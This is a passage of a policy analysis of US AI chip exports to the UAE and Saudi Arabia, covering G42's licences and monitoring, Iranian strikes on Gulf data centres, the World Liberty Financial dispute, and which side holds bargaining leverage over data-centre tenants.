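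Some American politicians doubt that G42 has fully cut its ties to China. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's head of economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties as far as he knew.

### Paying before the chips arrived

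The UAE made its largest financial promise in March 2025, when it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Spread evenly, that is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The Emirati trade minister said in July 2026 that the investments were ahead of schedule. It is hard to know how much of the pledge is a concession, because Emirati funds were already large investors in the United States and would have bought some of these assets anyway.

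In May the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three groups and put the UAE in the middle group, which faced a cap on chips. Senate Democrats cite a report that scrapping the rule would let the UAE get three or four times as many chips. But the withdrawal helped every country in the middle group, so it was only partly a concession to Abu Dhabi. The older licence requirement remained, so the UAE still needed permission for each purchase.

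The presidents unveiled the campus two days later. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres and offer cloud services from them across the region, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. The UAE therefore accepted foreign operators before any of the data centres were running. IEEE ComSoc reported that only the first 200 megawatts were firm at that stage, which is 4% of the planned campus.

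According to Leber and colleagues, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and got permission for about a third of that. By July 2026, it had received only a "first batch" of unknown size. Disputes inside the Trump administration had held up exports, and Emirati leaders had grown openly frustrated.

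For more than a year, the UAE paid in advance and the supplier chose when to deliver, as one would expect if the United States held the leverage before the chips arrived. But some of the delay may have come from disagreements among officials rather than from a plan to extract more money.

### Monitoring and ownership

In February 2026 Helberg told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system meant to show US officials whether anyone is using G42's clusters in breach of American export rules. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that tracks every workload cryptographically and checks in real time who is using the chips.

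If the system works as described, it covers the remote use that a physical inspection misses. But Helberg called the system voluntary, and Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to write the standards Washington will use to judge it.

The July rule then made the monitoring more important, because it seems to have ended the old licence conditions on remote access. The monitoring is voluntary, yet it may now be one of the main checks the United States has left. G42 could switch it off, and BIS could respond by withdrawing G42's approval, so both sides can still take back what they conceded.

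Selling G42 would be much harder to reverse. In early September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. According to Bloomberg, nobody had made a final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that Emirati officials had said G42 would become a mainly American-owned company. On that account, the July upgrade and the sale are parts of one deal, and the United States fulfilled its side first. The talks, two months after the upgrade, should therefore probably not count as a new concession.

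G42 may also want the money. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that it is looking for outside capital as well as chips. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, so adding more American shareholders would not be a major change unless they gained control.

TNW argues that American ownership is attractive to G42 because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing". That overstates the benefit, because even a US-owned G42 would need BIS to extend its approval past April. If G42 sold to American owners before getting the extension, it would have made an almost irreversible concession, and BIS could still refuse to extend the approval.

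### The war with Iran

Amazon said "objects" struck one of its data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026 and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain that month. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain.

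Iran justified its choice of these targets by citing American support for the Gulf's AI industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a map in the video that placed the site next to Al Dhafra Air Base, which American aircraft use.

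It is unclear how much computing the strikes disabled. Leber and colleagues wrote in July that Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March. Amazon described its service as degraded and told customers to avoid parts of the network, which suggests other parts still worked. DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of the drone strikes, so official statements may understate the damage.

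In Vernon's theory, the main threat to a foreign investor's property is the host government. No Gulf host is known to have interfered with a tenant's equipment, but a neighbour has bombed several tenants' buildings. A tenant worried about losing its chips now has at least as much reason to ask about air defences as about expropriation.

The war also made data centres in the region more expensive. Leber and colleagues modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States.

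Epoch AI estimates the cost of the campus's first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. Under the same assumptions, insurance would add about $38 million a year and extra building costs roughly $250 million. Armour and blast protection might add $380 million to $530 million, if one accepts an estimate of 5% to 7% from a company that sells blast-proof panels. A six-month delay would be the largest of these costs, at about $1 billion, if G42 had already bought its chips and they lost 35% of their value a year.

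These costs improve the tenants' bargaining position, because building at home now looks better by comparison. Some tenants kept investing anyway. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Amazon said it would make up to 50 megawatts available in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and that Microsoft confirmed its Saudi data centres would open to customers in November 2026.

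OpenAI was more guarded. It said it was making good progress in the UAE, but it had withdrawn from other foreign Stargate sites, and the first phase of the campus reportedly no longer had the Stargate name.

### What the UAE gained from the war

The war with Iran gave the UAE something new to offer Washington. Soon after it began, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. When BIS eased its controls in July, it cited the UAE's support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

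Emirati officials pointed to India as a precedent. The United States named India a major defence partner in 2016 and later gave it the export status that the UAE wanted. But the UAE had been a major defence partner since September 2024, and for 22 months the designation had not secured it that status. The war is the most obvious reason for the change.

Leber and colleagues think the United States got little in return. They saw no new security commitments from the UAE and no concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The upgrade makes more sense if it was a reward for help already given. American commanders may also have wanted to keep that help coming, since the fighting was not over. In the same month, the two militaries set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi to work on AI.

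However, the strikes made American air defence more valuable to the UAE, even as they made the UAE's support more valuable to the United States. The UAE was not well placed to threaten the United States while it was under missile attack and relying on American help to defend itself.

### Two finished buildings and a dispersed campus

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks. Four people familiar with the matter said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The authorities were also considering air defences and underground halls (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Less than three months later, G42 announced that it had finished two buildings on the original site.

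Both reports can be true, because they cover different parts of the project. Contractors started clearing land for the two buildings in June 2025, and by November the buildings were partly built, according to Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images. More than 5,000 people were working on the first phase that December. With so much already spent, it made sense to finish the two buildings.

Epoch AI saw no clear sign of other buildings in November 2025. If that was still true when the war began, the UAE could move most of the other 4.8 gigawatts without abandoning much. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the revised plan. Khazna is now preparing for the next phase, and where it builds should show whether the plan was approved.

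The war probably slowed the first phase a little.

| When | Expected completion of the first 200 megawatts |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | End of 2026 |
| December 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| December 2026 | Buildings finished, commissioning about to begin |

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, gave the third-quarter target in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The builders missed it by at least two months but roughly kept to the original schedule, taking about 18 months from bare land to finished buildings. Leber and colleagues estimate that the UAE took an average of 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war, so this was fast even with commissioning still to come.

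Dispersing the campus would also make it easier for the UAE to hold back each hall until it had permission for that hall's chips. The UAE would probably pay more per megawatt, because each site would need its own power connection, cooling and guards.

### Humain's slower start

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Saudi Arabia's Humain would buy several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000. By November the plan had grown to up to 600,000 over three years, including some in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Humain received at least some Nvidia chips that December.

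In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 GPUs, or 4.5% of the 600,000 in the earlier plan. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the programme was due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026, with larger deployments planned from the middle of 2027. Humain has not said that it has dropped the 600,000-chip plan, which has two years left, but the October programme is much closer in size to the 18,000 chips Humain first announced.

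Washington had licensed only 35,000 chips, but even with unlimited licences, Humain would have had nowhere in Saudi Arabia to put most of the 600,000. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need 1.2 gigawatts, and all the kingdom's data centres together had a capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026. In October Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

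Humain also needs outside money because the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to rely on it less. Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public by 2029 and hopes to raise $2.5 billion from investors for new data centres. Aramco holds 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

The state loans that Humain signed in November are a small example of a host sinking money before the chips arrive. One, of up to $293 million, will pay for GPUs that need about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times what those GPUs need. Building grid equipment early is less risky than building empty data halls, since a substation has other uses. The GPU loan comes to about $12 million a megawatt, roughly half what the equipment at Stargate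 UAE seems to cost, so Humain may need other funding for the rest.

AMD gives Humain a second supplier, though one also under Washington's control. Their joint venture plans to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*.

Humain is still offering to invest in companies to attract them as tenants, which a host with strong leverage over tenants would not need to do. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said a planned investment fund of $10 billion or more would back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom.

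Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. If he is right, Riyadh may be getting ready to give up some ownership before the United States has formally asked.

### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Critics of the chip deals have another explanation for American generosity. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched. Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, was a co-founder. Senate Democrats say that entities belonging to the Trump family reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

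In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the money backing the currency. Senate Democrats cite an estimate of $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

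The Democrats list ten US decisions that they say benefited the UAE and "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Five concern AI chips or chip companies. They include the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, the 500,000-chip framework and the November 2025 licence for G42. The others include an arms sale, the end of a lawsuit against Binance and a pardon for its founder.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. Helberg rejected the charge at the February hearing, saying it assumed that the UAE had got technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have acted improperly.

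The timing alone does not prove the charge, and some items on the list are weak evidence for it. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries that had not bought a stake in World Liberty. Humain got the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 on the same day, but the comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also has business interests in Saudi Arabia. The tenth item is G42's own monitoring scheme, which at least partly burdens the company.

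Helberg's defence is not conclusive either. A government that wants to export chips still has to decide who gets them first and on what conditions, and a personal tie could influence those decisions without changing the overall policy. That possibility is harder to dismiss because the 49% stake stayed secret for about a year after the sale.

This kind of influence would be useful to the UAE, but it would depend on who was president and would not grow as the campus added chips. A Congress or an administration hostile to Trump might even treat it as a reason to reopen the deal.

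### Did the terms move towards the host?

Between May 2025 and July 2026, the UAE's terms improved a great deal while G42 was spending heavily on the campus. This resembles an obsolescing bargain only superficially, because most of the money sunk in the campus was the host's own and OpenAI had no computing running there to lose.

In November 2025, Washington gave Emirati and Saudi companies equal chip allowances, even though two large buildings were going up in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia's Humain had much less to show. If progress on the ground had determined the allowances, the UAE should have received a larger one. The comparison is rough, but it seems more likely that American officials wanted to treat two partners alike.

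Eight months later, Washington eased its controls on the UAE but not on Saudi Arabia. By then the UAE had supported the war, G42 had agreed to the monitoring, and Emirati officials had reportedly promised American ownership. The $1.4 trillion pledge and the World Liberty stake came before November, so they do not easily explain why the two countries' treatment diverged afterwards, though they may still have helped Sheikh Tahnoon get a hearing. The war is the most likely main cause of the July upgrade, but a comparison of only two countries cannot rule out others.

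Some of the record fits reverse hold-up better than Vernon's theory. G42 agreed to the monitoring after it had won its first licence but before the first chips arrived, when the supplier's leverage should be near its peak. The reported talks about selling control came when the halls were nearly finished. Washington also sought more intrusive concessions from G42 over time, from replacing a Chinese supplier to sharing data on every workload to giving up control of the company.

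The July upgrade does not fit neatly with the idea that the supplier was intent on pressuring the host, because it lifted the licence requirement five months before the first halls were ready. The supplier did keep one source of leverage by setting G42's approval to expire in April.

The Gulf states also have leverage as investors. MGX raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest funds ever dedicated to AI, and state-backed Gulf investors are major backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fattah and colleagues argue that this investment makes it harder for AI companies to break ties with the region. The UAE has also kept some options open. MGX recently put more money into a data centre in Paris with the French AI company Mistral, although the UAE's ambassador in Washington says the country is "not hedging".

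There is little public evidence of the bargaining that Vernon's theory describes most directly, between a host country and a foreign company already operating there. Nothing public suggests that the UAE raised its demands on Microsoft after the company had spent billions there, and Microsoft later promised to spend more. However, a moderate increase in rents or power prices could have stayed private. OpenAI's project will not be a test of the theory until its servers are running and it has customers who would notice if the servers stopped.

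## How analysts judge the hosts' leverage

Nobody has reported a Gulf government pressing an American tenant for new terms, so we have to rely partly on expert opinion to judge whether one would. That opinion is weak evidence, because AI data centres of this size have existed for only a few years, no analyst has a record of correct forecasts about them, and several analysts have a stake in the answer. Even the analysts who worry most about Gulf leverage thought in 2025 that Washington had more leverage, though they doubted this would last.

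### Fears of a new dependence

The best-known warning is *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), published in *Foreign Policy* in May 2025, days before President Trump's visit to the Gulf. They argued that unlimited chip exports would leave AI "at the whims of autocratic regimes" and could create a dependency as lasting and destructive as America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil. In their view, restricting the chips to American companies would not solve the problem, because once one AI developer used cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals would feel pressure to follow.

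The authors, both then at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also wrote that the United States had the leverage to "drive a hard bargain" for the time being, because China could not export AI chips at scale. They wanted the United States to keep the largest data centres at home and to allow Emirati companies only enough chips for models a generation behind the best.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Compute Coalition* that power shortages and political opposition would prevent the United States from building the world's AI infrastructure alone. In a 2025 article they had been more confident, calling worries about an American energy shortage overblown. If the later view is right, Gulf hosts have more leverage than the 2025 article implied. The three writers still prefer to build in friendly democracies such as Canada and Finland.

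*The Compute Coalition* also comes close to restating Vernon. It argues that a government can more easily supervise and bargain with a company that has already invested on its territory than with one that serves customers there from abroad. It compares AI computing with oil, and suggests that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that share offline.

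Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, are more doubtful about the oil comparison. In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written as war with Iran loomed, they describe an "asymmetric interdependence" in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on the United States for advanced technology. An oil-style embargo would be difficult because AI depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, and no single region controls them all. Yacoubian and Zabin call the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" but don't estimate how much of the world's computing those states would provide.

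These assessments are less independent of one another than they seem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote three of the most detailed ones, including the July 2026 analysis of the UAE's export upgrade, which they wrote with Leber. Phillips-Robins had earlier advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, which issued the chip limits that Trump withdrew. That job gave him inside knowledge of the subject, but also a reason to defend the administration's policy.

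### Pressure short of seizure

A host that wanted more from a tenant could start by raising the price of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over a twelve-year life. Doubling its electricity price would cost about $441 million, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million. If moving to another country meant a year without computing, a tenant would probably do better to stay and pay double. The comparison is rough because the model covers delays before a site opens, and a company that already had customers might lose more from an interruption.

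But charging more for electricity would not earn the host much. In the model, a 100-megawatt site of new Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, and electricity costs less than 5% of revenue. Doubling the electricity price for a 200-megawatt site, the size of the first stage in Abu Dhabi, would therefore raise less than $240 million a year. A 10% tax on revenue would raise about twice as much, but other investors would notice it.

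The host could instead ask for computing time. Five per cent of a 200-megawatt site would be worth about $240 million a year at the model's prices. A government that couldn't buy enough chips might prefer this to cash. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, November 2026) reported that OpenAI had signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, some of them on public-sector uses of its AI. Nothing suggests that the emirate forced OpenAI to sign. But a host that did demand free or cheap services could present them as a partnership of this kind, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

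It would be even harder to prove that a delay was deliberate. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, which helps explain why the UAE builds so quickly, and they could just as easily tell them to delay one company's project. They could also hold up building permits, spare parts at customs or engineers' visas. In the American model, a three-month delay costs $178 million for every 100 megawatts.

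A host's leverage over a tenant depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns those at Stargate UAE, it would lose rent as soon as it shut OpenAI out, and delaying the next phase would leave its own buildings idle. Microsoft owns its chips in the UAE, so it would bear most of the loss if they stopped running, while the host would lose only its income from electricity and perhaps from the building. The host would therefore lose less by putting pressure on Microsoft than on OpenAI.

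The host might lose nothing by favouring a tenant's rival. G42 could offer its next data halls to xAI or Google without breaking any contract with OpenAI. The companies allowed on the campus compete fiercely. Mexico used similar competition in the 1960s, winning its 60% local-content rule because no carmaker wanted to leave the market to its competitors. The tactic works best during a shortage, when the host has several companies waiting for space.

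### Where else the tenants could go

All these forms of pressure are weaker if the tenant can get computing elsewhere, and the Gulf still has little computing capacity. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) is optimistic about the region, but cites a count of only about 1 gigawatt of data centres running or under construction at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. Humain wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2034, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026).

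| Site or group of sites | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All Gulf data centres | About 1 GW | Running or under construction at the end of 2024 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, first stage | 0.2 GW | Built but not yet running |
| Abu Dhabi campus, full plan | 5 GW | No firm completion date |
| Humain | 6.6 GW | Target for 2034 |
| AI computing in the United States | About 15 GW | Running at the start of 2026 |
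| OpenAI's Ohio campus | 10 GW | First 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

The American 15 gigawatts were about three-quarters of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 gigawatts. Abu Dhabi's first stage would have added 1% to that. AI data centres worldwide will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, according to a forecast that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, so the UAE would have at most 5% even if it finished the whole campus by then.

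That would be the kind of single-digit share *The Compute Coalition* warns about. But Saudi Arabia had 21% of world oil exports in 1973, and a company can move many computing jobs to another country over the internet if it has spare chips there. The Gulf's power supply also limits how much the world could come to depend on computing there. The six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and 100 gigawatts of data centres running constantly would use about 876 a year.

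In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in Ohio for a campus with at least 10 gigawatts of new power infrastructure, 50 times as much as the first stage in Abu Dhabi (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A copper company in Chile could not count on a new mine of that relative size opening at home. However, the first 800 megawatts in Ohio will not open until 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. The UAE may therefore have its greatest leverage over OpenAI in 2027, before Ohio opens, and lose some of it later even if OpenAI expands in Abu Dhabi.

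Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover the Ohio site owner's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears, including up to $105 billion if the owner has to sell the site at a loss. This would give Nvidia a financial reason to supply Ohio before Abu Dhabi when chips are scarce.

Microsoft depends on the UAE even less. It planned at least $5.5 billion of capital spending there from 2026 to 2029, or about $1.4 billion a year. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Alexander. If Microsoft accounts for a quarter of that, the UAE gets less than 1% of Microsoft's planned spending for the year.

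These shares understate one kind of dependence. A tenant may need local computing to serve governments and companies that will not send their data abroad. CSIS describes TAMM, an AI platform for Abu Dhabi's government services, as a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tenant also needs the goodwill of a government that is both its regulator and its customer, so a host could threaten this regional business even if the tenant had plenty of spare chips in America.

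### American opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres in the United States makes Gulf sites more valuable. By June 2026, legislators in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, had proposed bills to block new data centres. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, before counting the effects of the war. If opposition delayed American projects by a year, the gap would grow to about 9%. But sites in Finland, Canada and India, which were already within about 5.5% of the value of an American site, would then also be worth more than American ones. A Gulf host that tried to charge tenants the full 9% could lose them to one of those countries.

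The war has the opposite effect. In the model, a short war leaves the UAE 1.7% behind the United States, and a longer one 7.8%. The insurance premium in the model may be too low. The short-war case uses an annual premium of 0.5% of capital cost, but the paper also cites an estimate of $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began, which is ten times as much. At that rate, insuring the first stage in Abu Dhabi would cost about $300 million a year if the stage costs a fifth of the $30 billion that The Straits Times gives for the full gigawatt, or $380 million on Epoch AI's higher estimate. In the Straits Times article, Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens.

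American opposition to data centres probably gives Gulf hosts less new leverage than it first appears to. If one town rejects a data centre, the developer may simply build it in another state. The opposition hasn't stopped the largest projects, since OpenAI signed its Ohio lease while the backlash was growing.

### Renewed permission and Gulf rivalry

Other analysts think the supplier has the advantage because it can keep setting conditions. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposed in 2025 that Washington make continued access to chips depend on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI, and suggested that Gulf governments could replace some Chinese cloud services with American ones. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes American approval as "a continuing condition of many Gulf projects". That description fits G42, whose approval expires in April 2027, better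 than it fits Emirati ministries or Microsoft, whose approvals have no end date.

Washington may not use its power to impose conditions consistently. Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei equipment in its 5G network despite American objections since 2019, and has avoided the complete break with Chinese suppliers that G42 had to make. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asks whether the Saudi relationship is too large for Washington to apply the same pressure. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, expects the country that leads in deploying AI computing worldwide to gain leverage over the rules for its use. If American officials believe this, they have another reason for restraint, because with every cut-off they would lose some of the influence they hoped to gain from exporting.

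The second argument that leverage favors the supplier is that the Gulf states compete with each other. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building separate AI infrastructure instead of buying chips together. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, this weakens the whole region's bargaining position. Alexander agrees that the six monarchies have no common approach to AI, though they have cooperated before in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals. Mohammed Soliman has proposed shared AI infrastructure and investment funds, but Alexander sees no sign of either.

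The rivalry between Saudi Arabia and the UAE gives little leverage to a tenant already in Abu Dhabi. Because Saudi Arabia has so few data centres and the chips still require US licences, OpenAI could not credibly threaten to move a gigawatt of computing to Riyadh next year. The rivalry matters more before a company chooses a site, when it can ask each government for cheaper power or more investment.

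Joint bargaining would also help the hosts more against tenants than against Washington. If both governments agreed on minimum rents, a new tenant would have to accept them or look outside the Gulf. But a chip-buying cartel would not control the supply of chips as OPEC's members controlled their oil. It would still need export approvals, and Washington could refuse all its members at once.

### Gulf money in American AI companies

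Gulf investors' stakes in AI companies also give the region leverage that does not depend on its data centres. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic and xAI, Phenomenal World reports, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI before Elon Musk merged it with SpaceX.

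OpenAI's latest financing suggests that this money matters most when other investors think the price is too high. The company sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. After some investors objected, OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. It also cut the planned round by at least a third. By 6 November, a group of UAE investors including MGX was set to be the largest investor, with a commitment of several billion dollars, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. Japan's SoftBank and the American investment firm Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions.

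In October, Emirati funds were discussing a new investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI, which would buy only about 0.8% of the company. Their influence would come mainly from OpenAI's need for more money. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments by July, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The whole funding round, of up to $20 billion, would cover only 3% of that.

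But OpenAI has other ways to raise money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and plans to go public in 2027. Its rival Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press. Gulf funds should therefore have the most influence when other investors are nervous, and much less when stock investors are eager to buy into AI companies.

While OpenAI was raising the money, it was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, according to one person who spoke to CNBC. OpenAI may have had to take space in Abu Dhabi to get the investment, which would be evidence of host leverage. Or the UAE may have offered the investment to attract a tenant that had other choices. The terms would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the UAE has leverage, OpenAI should be paying more than the market rate or renting space it would not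 otherwise want.

Past investments have not given the Gulf much control. Phenomenal World, which is critical of American power in the region, argues that two decades of investment in Silicon Valley brought little technology or productive capacity to the Gulf. Gulf capital is also small compared with what the industry spends. According to figures in *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, three large funds in Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Qatar together invested $22.9 billion in AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Four American companies planned to spend 28 times as much in 2026.

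Some of the investments also leave the Gulf exposed. In October 2025, MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, at a valuation of $40 billion. Aligned has 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about five times what the whole Gulf had at the end of 2024. An American state could raise Aligned's taxes or delay its permits, just as the UAE could do to Microsoft, and American voters seem to favour such measures.

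Shares in AI companies are less exposed to this kind of pressure because they are not tied to a place. A fund that expected trouble could try to sell them, which is easier with a listed company like Anthropic than with OpenAI. But the US government could freeze both shares and data centres in a serious dispute.

The Gulf's equity stakes probably help it more by winning allies than by giving it shareholder votes. A company that hopes for Gulf money in its next round has a reason to lobby for Gulf chip licences. But such allies may not be able to stop a determined government, as Kennecott found in Chile.

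### Interests and testable claims

Several supporters of closer ties could benefit from them. Olanoff, a founding partner of a venture capital firm, makes a favourable case in *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*, on the website of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Soliman argued for cooperation in 2025 while at the Middle East Institute, and has since joined McLarty Associates, which advises companies. The UAE government or its state companies have donated to the Atlantic Council, the Middle East Institute and CSIS. These donations do not show who is right, and the CSIS article criticises Emirati surveillance at some length.

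Some of the analysts' claims are specific enough to compare with later events or with other forecasts.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China cannot export AI chips at scale (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025) | Correct so far. Huawei put off its worldwide launch in September 2026. |
| If Washington turns the Gulf away, China will quickly fill the gap (Soliman (2025)) | Untested, because Washington did not turn the Gulf away. Huawei's shortage makes it less likely for chips. |
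| A war with Iran could endanger Gulf data centres (CSIS, before the war) | Correct. Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon sites in March 2026. |
| Washington can use chip access to limit Gulf investment in Chinese AI (Lawfare, 2025) | Leber and colleagues saw no new concessions on China when Washington eased its controls in July 2026. |
| Humain's 6.6 GW would handle 6–7% of the world's AI work in 2034 (Phenomenal World, June 2026) | Probably too high. It implies a world total of about 100 GW, which other forecasters expect by 2030. |

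The most important claim, that American companies will come to depend on Gulf sites, is harder to check because the leases are secret. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may help, because American companies must disclose their most important contracts and risks when they go public. The prospectus could show how much computing OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi and what it would cost to leave.
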